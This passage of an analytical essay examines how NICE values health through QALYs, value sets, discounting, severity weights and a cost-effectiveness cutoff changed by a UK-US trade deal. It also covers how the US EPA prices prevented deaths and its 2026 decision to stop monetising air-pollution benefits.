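Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found the same pattern when they reran the models behind 39 NICE decisions. The median cost per QALY fell by 12 per cent for cancer drugs and rose by 59 per cent for non-cancer drugs that don't extend life. For non-cancer drugs that do extend life, the cost per QALY fell in 7 of 11 cases. They also found pairs of health states that the two value sets rank in opposite orders, so a change that once counted as an improvement can now count as a loss.

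The 59 per cent comes from only 11 results, for treatments of conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, and NICE warned against applying it to every drug that improves quality of life. Most of these treatments produced very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could bring the cost per QALY back down, and NICE did not expect patients to lose much access. But the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, tested the change on 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose some medicines or face restrictions on them (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). NICE itself has conceded that people with chronic and disabling conditions may lose out.

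None of this shows that the new set is wrong. It draws on much more recent preferences and better-controlled interviews, and it gives more weight to anxiety and depression, which people may take more seriously than they did in the 1990s. But as Cheng and colleagues note, no external standard exists for checking its accuracy. A migraine patient whose drug becomes harder to justify loses out because the weights changed, not because of any new discovery about migraine.

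### Health in thirty years' time

NICE's usual discount rate is 3.5 per cent a year, for health as well as money. At that rate, a QALY that a patient gains in thirty years counts as 1/1.035³⁰, or 0.36 of a QALY today. At 1.5 per cent it counts as 0.64.

The difference matters most for cures. Suppose a single treatment saves a child's life and gives them fifty years in full health. Those years are worth about 23.5 QALYs at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent and 35 at 1.5 per cent. If the treatment costs £1 million more than current care, the cost per QALY is about £42,600 at 3.5 per cent and £28,600 at 1.5 per cent. The change in discount rate alone moves the cost per QALY from above the present range to inside it.

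NICE can use 1.5 per cent for a treatment that restores people to full or nearly full health for a very long time when they would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment. That exception seems humane, but it is an awkward one. If later health deserves less weight because it comes later, this is as true of a cured child as of anyone else. If it doesn't, the 3.5 per cent rate undervalues vaccines and other prevention too. (Over centuries, as with climate change, the choice of rate can outweigh almost everything else.)

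### The disability objection

Suppose a drug gives each patient ten more years of life. That is 10 QALYs for people who spend those years in full health and 5 for people whose condition leaves them with a score of 0.5. If the drug costs £200,000 per patient, it costs £20,000 per QALY for the first group and £40,000 for the second, before discounting. Under the present cutoff, NICE would normally recommend it for the first group and reject it for the second, although everyone in both groups would gain ten years.

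The philosopher John Harris argued in 1987 that QALYs put disabled people in double jeopardy, because someone who already has poor health then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment. The National Council on Disability, which advises the US government, made a similar argument in 2019 and called for federal programmes to avoid QALYs.

Critics also object to taking the scores from the public. People who live with a disability often rate their quality of life higher than outsiders imagine. If the public gives a state 0.5 and the people in it would give it 0.8, part of the gap may come from the public's mistaken idea of what such a life is like. Using patients' own scores would correct that mistake, but it would also reduce the measured benefit of treating them. If wheelchair users rated their health at 0.9, a treatment that let them walk could gain each of them at most 0.1 QALYs a year.

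Defenders of the QALY reply that it rates states of health, not people. NICE assesses a drug for everyone with a given disease and doesn't score individual patients, so a wheelchair user with breast cancer gets the same drug as any other patient with breast cancer. This is a good answer for most drugs, but not for those that treat the disabling condition itself, because then all the patients have the low score.

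Their other main reply is that the low score also gives treatments for disability their value. A therapy that raises a patient from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten years produces 4 QALYs. If a year at 0.5 counted as much as a year at 1, improving that patient's health would produce none. The philosopher Peter Singer and three colleagues added in 1995 that people who did not know whether they would be disabled would choose to maximise QALYs, because that would give them the best overall prospects. That may be true, but the argument is harder to make to someone who has been disabled since birth and is being asked to accept a rule that puts them at a disadvantage.

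The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US non-profit organisation that assesses drug prices, uses a second measure to address the objection. This measure, equal value of life years, counts every added year of life at the same score of about 0.85, roughly the average for the US population. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway still count as usual. In the example above, both groups would gain about 8.5.

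Equal value of life years doesn't distinguish between two drugs that extend the same patients' lives equally but leave them with different quality of life. Suppose both drugs give ten more years, one at a quality score of 0.5 and the other at 0.8. The first gains 5 QALYs and the second gains 8, but both get 8.5 in equal value of life years, although any patient would prefer the second. The institute reports both measures, which seems the right response. If a drug looks cost-effective on only one, readers can see that the recommendation depends on how they value added years with a disability.

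US law restricts the use of QALYs but doesn't ban them. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration care in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, partly because the surveys behind it reflected assumptions about disabled people's quality of life. The 2010 Affordable Care Act forbids Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY cutoff to decide coverage or payment. When Congress let Medicare negotiate some drug prices in 2022, it also barred officials from using evidence in ways that treat extending the life of a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending anyone else's. A 2024 health department rule applies a similar principle to organisations that receive federal health funding when they use such measures to deny or limit care.

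Researchers and companies can still calculate QALYs. A bill to ban their use in all federal health programmes passed the House of Representatives in February 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended without a Senate vote. The US government has negotiated the level of a cutoff in England, although US law forbids Medicare from using that kind of cutoff.

### Extra weight for severe illness

Since 2022, NICE has given extra weight to QALYs for people with severe illnesses. It measures severity by how much health patients lose under current care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs they lose, and the proportional shortfall is that number as a share of the QALYs they would otherwise expect.

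| Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 QALYs | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

If the two tests give different weights, the higher one applies. Patients who would normally expect 20 more QALYs but can expect only 6 have an absolute shortfall of 14 and a proportional shortfall of 70 per cent, so they get a weight of 1.2. Older patients who would normally expect 8 but can expect only 0.3 lose 7.7 QALYs, which is 96 per cent of what they had left, so they get a weight of 1.7. If only the absolute test applied, old people could almost never qualify for a higher weight.

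A weight of 1.7 has the same effect as raising the upper end of the cutoff from £35,000 to £59,500. It also partly answers the disability objection. If the patients with a score of 0.5 would die soon without the £200,000 drug, they would probably qualify for the top weight, and their 5 QALYs would count as 8.5. The cost would fall from £40,000 to about £23,500 per weighted QALY, below the lower end of the range. With a weight of 1.2, it would be about £33,300. But the weight depends on how bad the outlook is under current care. A drug that adds three years for people who already have many years left to live might get no extra weight.

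NICE adopted the severity weights after a long review that included public deliberation, replacing a rule that favoured treatments at the end of life. OHE says its research shows that the present weights do not match what the public wants. It also points out a tension between the weights and the new value set, both of which rest on surveys of the public. The value set tends to favour drugs that extend life in the final months, which the severity weights had made less of a priority.

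### What the cutoff is supposed to measure

The NHS has a limited budget, so money for a new drug usually comes from other services, such as nursing, hip operations or cancer screening. NICE's manual says the cutoff should reflect the health lost when those services shrink. By that standard, the right cutoff is largely a question of fact. If the NHS typically produces a QALY for £15,000, spending £30,000 to gain one through a new drug means losing two elsewhere.

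*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old range came from the judgment of the people who set up the system rather than from such evidence, partly because none existed when NICE began. Later, Karl Claxton of the University of York and his colleagues compared spending and death rates across the NHS and estimated that an extra QALY costs the service about £13,000. Other estimates from the same research group go as low as £6,000, and the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) uses £15,000 in its impact assessments.

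Even the old cutoff looks too high against these figures. By one estimate, the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 produced 3.75 million QALYs, while the same money could have produced 5 million elsewhere in the NHS. At £15,000 each, 5 million QALYs cost £75 billion, so the drugs cost an average of £20,000 per QALY. If other NHS services actually cost more than £20,000 per QALY, the drugs did more good than the services they displaced.

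Nobody can observe the displaced QALYs directly, so the estimates depend on statistical comparisons between areas and on the assumption that managers cut services of average value. If managers cut waste instead, the loss would be smaller. Still, Vallejo-Torres and colleagues say that studies with different methods and data have all put the cost of a QALY well below £20,000, and evidence for a figure above £30,000 would have to overturn most of that work.

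### A cutoff in a trade deal

On 1 December 2025, the UK government announced an agreement with the United States on medicines. British drug exports to the US would face no tariffs for at least three years. In return, the UK would spend more on new medicines, reduce the rebates that drug companies pay to the government, and change how NICE assesses drugs. The science minister's January letter to a parliamentary committee (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2026) lists two changes to how NICE assesses drugs: the higher cutoff and the new EQ-5D value set. NICE had not yet put the value set out to consultation.

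The new cutoff raised the lower figure by 25 per cent and the upper one by 17 per cent, though commentators often call the whole change a 25 per cent increase.

NICE (2025) forecast that the change would let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year. It was already recommending about 70 a year, or 91 per cent of those it assessed. Such a small increase suggests that much of the extra money will go on higher prices for drugs the NHS would have bought anyway. Suppose a drug gives each patient 2 extra QALYs. Under the old upper limit of £30,000 per QALY, its maker could charge up to £60,000 more per patient than current care costs. Under the new limit of £35,000, it can charge up to £70,000 more. For 1,000 patients, the NHS would pay up to £10 million more for the same health gain. At £15,000 per QALY, that money would have bought about 670 QALYs elsewhere.

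Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the higher cutoff would bring the population no additional benefit and "just make healthcare more expensive" (*NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, 2025). NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, has since said that further increases would bring diminishing returns, according to Bangor University (2026).

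The industry replies that the 91 per cent leaves out drugs that companies never submit to NICE, or withdraw when they expect a refusal. The Pharmaceutical Journal found that companies had been abandoning a growing share of appraisals, probably in part because of the cutoff. This is a fair objection to the forecast, since nobody knows how many of these drugs a higher cutoff would bring back, but whether the NHS should pay £35,000 per QALY for them is a separate question.

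### Ministers' new power

NICE had always set the cutoff itself, so the government had to change the law to carry out the deal. DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) explains that the health secretary can now direct NICE to use a particular cutoff for new medicines, including those for very rare diseases, where NICE has used a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000. Ministers cannot direct NICE's other methods, and NICE no longer has to consult anyone about changes that follow from such a direction.

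The government's main reason was that the cutoff is "a matter of public policy", because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and so elected ministers should decide it. DHSC added that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that was the government's to make.

Most of the 203 people and organisations that responded to the government's consultation disliked the plan, and 76 per cent opposed dropping the duty to consult. Many feared political interference. Several instead wanted ministers to be able to change other settings as well, such as the discount rate. Among businesses, 62 per cent disagreed with limiting the power to the cutoff, but DHSC refused to extend it.

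OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* agrees that elected politicians should arguably set the cutoff, because it ought to reflect aims such as economic growth as well as health. But it questions whether any evidence supported £25,000 to £35,000 in particular, and says ministers still have no transparent way to receive and review evidence before the next change. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues are more hostile, asking why analysts should carefully estimate the cost of a QALY if NICE then compares it with a number from a trade negotiation.

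The government is right that someone accountable to voters should decide whether to give up some health for lower tariffs. That is a value judgment, and economists at York or NICE have no special authority to make it. But how much health the country gives up is a factual question, and calling the whole cutoff a matter of public policy makes it easier to leave that question unanswered. Ministers could have stated how much health they were giving up and how much trade and investment they expected in return, but DHSC did not publish its impact assessment. *The UK government must publish a detailed impact assessment* reports that the full text of the deal appeared only on the eve of the Easter weekend, when the new cutoff was already in force.

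NICE could partly fix this without defying ministers if its committees applied the official cutoff but also published the estimated health loss beside each decision. For a drug at £35,000 per QALY, about 2.3 QALYs would be lost elsewhere for each one gained, if the DHSC's estimate of £15,000 per QALY is right.

### Estimates of the deaths elsewhere

There was no official estimate, so Claxton, who once sat on a NICE appraisal committee, and a York colleague made their own. They calculated that each extra £1 billion a year for new medicines would cause about 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. Claxton told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that by 2033 the deal would have caused more excess deaths than Covid. A government spokesperson disputed the calculations and said the deal would increase access to medicines "without taking essential funding from our frontline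 NHS services".

In July 2026 the BMJ published a fuller estimate, *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, by Cross, Claxton and Hill. They calculated that keeping the government's promise to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of national income would cost the NHS in England an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. They also calculated that the resulting loss of other services would lead to about 229,000 excess deaths, or 291,000 if the effects on social care are included.

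The two totals imply spending of about £195,000 and £154,000 per death, both below the £222,000 implied by Claxton's earlier figure of 4,500 deaths per £1 billion. Cross and colleagues say they updated the evidence with recent death rates, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the gap shows how sensitive the total is to one disputed input.

They also write that the new value set will raise the number of QALYs NICE credits to new medicines for the same actual benefit. They cite the study by Biz and colleagues, which found an increase for cancer drugs but a decrease for non-cancer drugs that don't extend life.

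*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* disputes the estimate in its title on several grounds. The deaths are a modelled difference between two futures, and nobody will ever be able to identify the people concerned. The calculation omits the health gained from new medicines and the fall in their prices, often by more than 90 per cent, once patents expire. It also assumes that nothing would have changed without the deal, when the alternative may have been tariffs and drug companies leaving the country.

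The critique then applies the same method to the recent pay rises for England's resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. This shows, as the critique intends, that the method can produce a frightening number for almost any large expense. But that is little reason to distrust the method, because pay rises that the NHS has to fund from its existing budget do displace other care, and someone deciding on them should want to know how much. The comparison is a better argument for always reporting the benefits alongside a count of deaths.

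Counting the benefits reduces the loss but may not eliminate it. Even if all £44.7 billion bought new health at £35,000 per QALY, with none going on higher prices for existing purchases, the NHS would gain about 1.3 million QALYs. At £15,000 each, the same money would have produced about 3 million QALYs in other services. The drugs would produce more health than those services only if their later fall in price more than doubled the health that each pound buys, or if the £15,000 figure were badly wrong. Gains outside the NHS could still justify the deal. AstraZeneca announced £300 million of British investment in April 2026 and credited the new pricing arrangement, but ministers haven't said how much lost health they think such investment is worth.

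The government's assurance about frontline services depends on where the money comes from. Cross and colleagues say the NHS has to pay out of budgets fixed six months before the deal. If the Treasury provided new money instead, the NHS would not have to cut anything, but the £44.7 billion would be unavailable for schools, tax cuts or more NHS staff. A figure based on NHS death rates would no longer measure that loss.

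The first figures on the benefits came from the industry. In November 2026 the ABPI estimated that the higher cutoff could help 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Those patients will know which drug they received, but a man whose heart disease goes unnoticed because his GP surgery had one nurse fewer will not know that the cutoff contributed.

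## The value of a statistical life in US air pollution rules

NICE judges new drugs against a price for a year of healthy life, while US regulators usually put a price on a prevented death, called the value of a statistical life (VSL). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used the VSL for decades to compare the cost of cleaner air with the benefits to health. Its analysis of a 2024 proposal to limit pollution from gas turbines used a VSL of $12.8 million (EPA, 2024). When the EPA issued the final rule in January 2026, it stopped pricing the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, which had made up most of the priced benefits of many air rules.

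### What people pay for a small reduction in risk

The VSL is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that reduction:

VSL = payment per person / reduction in risk

Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. This figure is based on what each person would pay to remove a small risk, not what they would pay to escape certain death, and few of them could raise $10 million.

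Economists can estimate these payments from wages. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of a fatal accident each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Dividing $1,000 by 1/10,000 again gives a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use statistical methods to separate the effect of danger on wages from that of skill, hours or discomfort. If they overlook that roofers work outdoors in winter, they will count some of the extra pay for cold as pay for danger and overestimate the VSL. The method also assumes that workers know the risks and could have taken a safer job. Someone with only one job offer may accept little extra pay for danger, however much she values her life.

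Surveys can cover people without jobs and risks that don't occur at work, but the payments are hypothetical and people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. If people say they would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk but only $120 to remove one twice as large, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second implies $6 million.

The $12.8 million is an average from 26 wage and survey studies published between 1974 and 1991, in 2022 dollars. EPA kept it because its scientific advisers had endorsed it and new guidance was not ready. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique from the economic research institute Resources for the Future, cites newer evidence from an international review of 277 studies, including 30 new US studies from 2009 to 2023.

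As with the Green Book's value for a prevented death, newer studies could not show that the extra pay people accept for dangerous work is the right basis for public protection. Air pollution rules also protect people who never accepted such pay, such as a child with asthma who lives near a power station.

EPA's treatment of income also involves a value judgment. Richer people tend to pay more to reduce a risk, and EPA raises the VSL as the country grows richer. Under its 2024 method, a 10 per cent rise in income raises the VSL by about 4 per cent. But EPA applies the same VSL to everyone alive at the same time, so a death in a wealthy suburb counts the same as one in a poor town. Most people would probably support that, but it means the agency accounts for differences in willingness to pay between generations and not within them.

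### From cleaner air to a sum of money

EPA calculates health benefits with a free program called BenMAP. The user supplies one map of pollution without the policy and another with it, both from a separate air quality model. For each area, BenMAP then applies a formula like this one, which EPA's *Environmental Benefits Mapping and Analysis Program User’s Manual* (2026) describes as typical:

deaths avoided = *Y*₀ × (1 − e^(−βΔ*c*)) × population

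*Y*₀ is the death rate before the policy, and Δ*c* is the fall in pollution. The effect estimate, β, is roughly the proportional change in the risk of death per unit change in pollution. It comes from epidemiological studies, which compare death rates among people who breathe cleaner and dirtier air.

Take a city of 1 million people where 1 per cent die each year. A policy lowers fine particles by 1 microgram per cubic metre, and β is 0.01. (These figures are invented.) The formula gives

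0.01 × (1 − e^(−0.01)) × 1,000,000 = 99.5

BenMAP multiplies the number of deaths avoided, 99.5, by the VSL of $12.8 million, which gives a benefit of about $1.27 billion. With β at 0.006, the policy would prevent about 60 deaths, for a benefit of about $770 million.

The table shows who makes each choice and whether it concerns facts or values.

| Step | Who chooses | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
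| Area to study | User | Value: a scope rule |
| Pollution with and without the policy | User, from another model | Mostly fact |
| Population and year | User, from the agency's data | Mostly fact |
| Death rate before the policy | Agency's default or user's data | Fact |
| Which health effects to count | User, from the agency's sets or their own | Mixture |
| Effect estimate, β | Agency's preferred studies or the user's | Mostly fact, with inductive risk |
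| Money value of each effect | Agency's default, the user's choice, or none | Mixture |

The choice of area can leave people out. An analyst who limits the study to the state that will pay for the policy omits any deaths the policy prevents downwind, outside the state. BenMAP also leaves out harm to ecosystems and the loss of clear views, whatever the user selects.

Choosing which health effects to count raises Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough. For the turbine proposal, EPA estimated only the effects that its scientific review had classed as caused or likely caused by the pollutant. It listed others, including diabetes and low birth weight, without estimating them. Setting the threshold at "likely" means deciding whether it is worse to overstate the benefits or to understate them.

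For some illnesses, the agency has no estimate of what people would pay to avoid them, so it uses the cost of treatment, which leaves out most of the suffering. This omission makes little difference to the total, because avoided deaths account for 98 per cent of the benefits given a dollar value for fine particles and 95 per cent of those for ozone. Halving the VSL would therefore cut the total nearly in half.

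BenMAP records these choices in task logs, which list every selection a user makes. EPA advises users who get different results from someone else to compare logs. But an official who reads "$1.27 billion" in a briefing is unlikely to open the log.

Users can also skip the valuation step and stop at the number of deaths and illnesses. EPA calls the step "recommended, but optional" and says money values make it easier to compare health benefits with costs. The manual is dated January 2026, the same month the agency stopped taking this step for its own rules on these pollutants.

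### Whether an older person's death should count for less

Many of the people who die from breathing fine particles are old, but the wage studies behind the VSL cover people of working age. In 2002, the EPA published an alternative estimate of the benefits of Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to reduce pollution from power plants. The agency valued a prevented death at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people 70 or older. The lower figure came from an earlier British survey about road safety, in which 70-year-olds were willing to pay less to reduce their risk than 40-year-olds.

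Critics called this the "senior death discount", and groups representing older people protested. In May 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the agency, announced that it would stop using the adjustment. Later that year the White House budget office told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age because the evidence was mixed, though it still allowed them to value years of life separately.

Part of this dispute is factual, and further surveys could help to measure how willingness to pay for a lower risk changes with age. An older person has fewer years to gain, but may also have more savings and fewer other uses for them, so willingness to pay need not fall in proportion to life expectancy.

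The rest of the dispute is about values. EPA already ignores that poor people pay less to avoid risk, so it could reasonably ignore a similar difference between old and young. A defender of the adjustment can reply that age differs from poverty because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young treats people equally over their whole lives. But people who were already 75 in 2002 would have received the lower value without ever having benefited from the higher one.

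Valuing life-years instead of lives makes age matter much more. If the VSL is $10 million and the typical worker in a wage study has 40 years left to live, each year is worth $250,000, ignoring discounting. Preventing a death with a rule that reduces soot, which mainly helps older people, would then generally be valued less than preventing one with a rule that makes factory machines safer.

| | Deaths prevented | Years gained by each person | Benefit at $10 million per life | Benefit at $250,000 per life-year |
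|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soot rule | 100 | 8 | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Machine rule | 30 | 40 | $300 million | $300 million |

If each rule costs $250 million, both are worth adopting when analysts count lives, but only the machine rule is when they count life-years. The death of someone with 8 years left is worth $2 million under this method, or 80 per cent less than a worker's. The adjustment that caused the protests took off less than 40 per cent. (The QALY goes further still, by giving less weight to years in poor health.)

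Counting lives is awkward too, because it ignores how long each death is delayed. A rule that gives 100 frail people one more month each is valued at $1 billion, the same as a rule that gives 100 workers another 40 years each. An analyst who reports totals based on both lives and life-years would at least show an official when the choice of measure changes the decision.

### The January 2026 turbine rule

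Gas turbines generate electricity, drive equipment in the oil and gas industry, and power some data centres. They emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles. The final rule, published on 15 January 2026, tightened the limits on these emissions for some types of new turbine and loosened them for large, efficient new turbines that run less than 45 per cent of the time.

EPA wrote in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" about the money value of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said it would therefore stop monetising these benefits until it was "confident enough in the modeling", but would still report the change in emissions.

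The agency mainly criticized a shortcut that multiplies the number of tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton. The criticism is fair because a ton released upwind of a large city harms more people than a ton released in a desert. The 2024 analysis had used the shortcut partly because nobody knew where companies would build the turbines.

The agency also listed other sources of uncertainty, including income growth, discount rates, the possibility of a safe level of exposure, and "mortality valuation". It classed mortality valuation as epidemiological, but epidemiologists can only estimate how many people die from pollution, not what preventing a death is worth. That is partly a value judgment, so the agency cannot settle it by waiting for better modelling.

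EPA still reported the costs in dollars. Its summary of the rule listed savings for industry of up to $87 million and annual emission reductions of up to 296 tons by 2032 (EPA, 2026), but these two results come from different forecasts in the full analysis. The efficient turbines save fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides than the ones they replace, so both results depend on whether companies build two or four of them every five years.

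| | Two efficient turbines every five years | Four efficient turbines every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Net saving for industry, at a 3 per cent discount rate | $34 million | $87 million |
| Change in nitrogen oxides in 2032 | −296 tons | −15 tons |
| Total change from 2027 to 2032 | −765 tons | +220 tons |

If industry saves $87 million, emissions fall by only 15 tons in 2032, and total emissions over the period rise. The analysts counted fuel savings over each efficient turbine's 30-year life but stopped counting its pollution in 2032. Someone who reads only the summary would not know about this scope rule.

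### Whether an unpriced benefit still counts

The EPA denies that it is ignoring health. A spokeswoman said the agency still considered health benefits but would not assign them a dollar amount for now, according to Michigan Public's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). Lee Zeldin, who runs the agency, also said it was still considering lives saved, Irfan reported for Vox.

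Critics answer that a benefit without a dollar value doesn't count in the total. Christa Hasenkopf, who directs a clean air programme at the University of Chicago, told Irfan that costs and benefits can only be compared "dollars-to-dollars". The law professor Richard Revesz told Michigan Public that officials find it easier to ignore benefits when only the costs have a concrete figure.

In principle, the agency is right that not monetising a benefit is different from ignoring it. Jeffrey Holmstead, who led its air office under George W. Bush, pointed out that for some rules on toxic pollutants, the agency assesses health benefits without giving them a dollar value. Officials could, for example, weigh savings of $87 million against an estimate of 20 deaths. But the turbine analysis doesn't estimate deaths. It gives tons of pollution and describes asthma, heart disease and premature death in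 general terms over several pages, so few readers could tell whether 220 extra tons of nitrogen oxides would kill nobody or dozens of people.

The agency still had to weigh one harm against another. Some turbines can remove nitrogen oxides with a system that uses ammonia, a little of which escapes and also helps form fine particles. The 2024 proposal would have based the limits for more turbines on this system. The agency chose weaker limits, partly because they would reduce ammonia. Environmental Defense Fund (2026), in a petition with three other environmental groups, calculated that in 2032 the final rule would lead to 178 fewer tons of ammonia than the proposal but at least 2,363 more tons of nitrogen oxides. Deciding which matters more requires some view of the harm each ton does. The 2024 analysis had stated that view in dollars and found that the benefit of reducing nitrogen oxides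 far outweighed the harm from ammonia. The 2026 decision still depended on such a view, but people outside the agency could not see what it was.

The missing figure had less legal effect than the headlines suggested. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress told the agency to base turbine limits on the best proven technology, taking its cost into account, and not on a comparison of costs with the dollar value of health benefits. Presidents have required that comparison through executive orders since the 1980s, but courts do not enforce those orders. The comparison mainly informs officials and lets the public judge their decisions.

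In an earlier dispute over mercury from power plants, the result depended heavily on which benefits were counted. The agency estimated that limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants would cost nearly $10 billion a year. Reducing those pollutants would bring benefits of only $4–6 million a year, but the same equipment would also remove fine particles, which added $37–90 billion. The limits would therefore cost around $2,000 for each dollar of benefit if only the intended benefits were counted, but return at least $3.70 for each dollar spent if all of them were. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate, but let it choose how.

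In January 2026 the agency complained that particles and ozone had accounted for most of the benefits even of rules aimed at other pollutants. Resources for the Future replies that analysts should count every effect of a rule, intended or not. That seems right, since preventing a heart attack helps the person just as much when the rule was meant to reduce mercury.

### Would a range have been enough?

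If the problem was false precision, the obvious remedy was to publish a range, and EPA had already done so. It put the total benefits of the turbine proposal at $200 million and $670 million, with alternative estimates of $150 million and $750 million. Readers seem unlikely to mistake so wide a range for a precise measurement. Environmental Defense Fund notes that the analysis also described its estimates as showing the rough size of the benefits, not what would actually happen each year.

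The complaint about false precision applies better to the agency's publicity. In 2024 the agency lowered the national standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. In its press release, quoted by Resources for the Future, it promised "as much as $77" of health benefits in 2032 for every dollar spent. It also cited up to 4,500 deaths prevented and up to $46 billion in net benefits. These are all upper figures, and a journalist could easily have reported the $77 as the expected return.

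Even so, the benefits exceeded the costs across a wide range of VSLs. The announced figures imply a cost of about $600 million. Dividing that by 4,500 deaths gives a break-even value of about $133,000 per death, around one hundredth of the VSL the agency was using. If the standard prevented half as many deaths, the break-even value would still be just $267,000. Someone could therefore have thought the VSL was ten times too high and still accepted the standard, though doubting that particles at these levels kill people would have been a reason to object.

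That doubt is the more serious part of the agency's case. The agency suggested separately counting the benefits of cleaning air that already meets the national standard, which it called the divide between clean air and unacceptable pollution. If it left those benefits out, a policy that lowered particles from 10 to 8 micrograms per cubic meter would get credit only for the fall from 10 to the standard of 9, and a policy that lowered them from 8 to 6 would get none.

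According to Resources for the Future, expert reviews have repeatedly found no safe level of pollution, and some studies suggest that each extra microgram does more harm in clean air than in dirty air. The standard reflects a judgment about how much risk to accept. Scientists are less certain about the effects at very low levels. The agency used to address this by showing how much of the total benefit came from reductions at each level of pollution, so a reader who distrusted the estimates for cleaner air could subtract them.

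A rough calculation shows what a range might have added to the turbine rule. According to the petition, the proposal would have cut nitrogen oxides by about 8,800 tons from 2027 to 2032, so benefits of $200–670 million come to roughly $23,000–76,000 per ton. At those values, the final rule's effect on health would range from a gain of $58 million, if companies build few efficient turbines, to a loss of $17 million, if they build many. In either case, the savings for industry would give the final rule greater net benefits than the old limits, at least until 2032.

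Compared with the stricter proposal, however, the final rule gives up at least 8,000 tons of reductions, worth between about $180 million and nearly $700 million, if the two analyses used similar forecasts. Officials could have compared that range with the extra cost to industry of the stricter limits. This estimate uses the national averages that the agency distrusts and leaves out ammonia, so it could be well off. But if the agency thought the true figure was closer to zero, it could have extended the range down to zero and explained why.

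Resources for the Future and the petitioners also object that the agency applied its new caution about uncertainty only to benefits. The agency acknowledged that it had probably overestimated the cost for some turbines, because it lacked data on a cheaper way to comply, but it still published the costs to three significant figures. The same standard should apply to both, so if a rough cost is useful enough to publish, a rough count of deaths is too.

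### Rules and lawsuits later in 2026

Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reported in March that six environmental and health groups had asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the turbine rule, and that the oil and gas industry was also challenging it. Environmental Defense Fund and its fellow petitioners separately asked the EPA to reconsider, arguing that the agency had changed a long-standing method without warning, new scientific evidence, or any mention of its own 400-page guidelines on economic analysis. Arnold & Porter's lawyers thought a court might examine that reasoning but was very unlikely to rule that the EPA must put a dollar value on the benefits of turbine limits.

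Other rollbacks followed. In February the agency weakened its limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, and health groups sued on 30 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Health Groups Sue EPA Over Power Plant Mercury Emissions Rule* (2026). In September it revoked most of the limits on greenhouse gases from fossil fuel power plants. Environmental and health groups are challenging that decision too, Gopal reported in *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt* (2026).

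In June the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2024 standard for fine particles, rejecting challenges from Republican states and business groups as well as the administration's own request to strike it down (Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*). Another court ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas meet the standard (Jones 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*). The promised $77 in benefits per dollar of cost could not have been the standard's legal basis, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency must set such standards without considering cost.

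Outside researchers have continued to estimate the effects in dollars. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing the greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion of harm through dirtier air, on top of the lost climate benefits. Deaths usually account for nearly all of such a total, so readers need to know which VSL the researchers used to estimate how many deaths it represents.

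## The social cost of carbon

The EPA also used to put a price on climate damage. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does to the world, from the year it is emitted onwards. Analysts multiply it by the number of tonnes a rule would prevent and compare the result with the rule's cost. Official US values for a tonne emitted in 2020 have ranged from about $1 to $190. Most of that range comes from the discount rate and from whether harm outside the United States counts, and only a little comes from better models.

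### From one tonne to a sum of money

The $190 comes from EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which divides the calculation into four steps.

1. Forecasters project the world's population, income and emissions up to the year 2300.
2. A climate model turns the emissions into temperatures. Analysts run it once as it stands and once with a little extra carbon dioxide.
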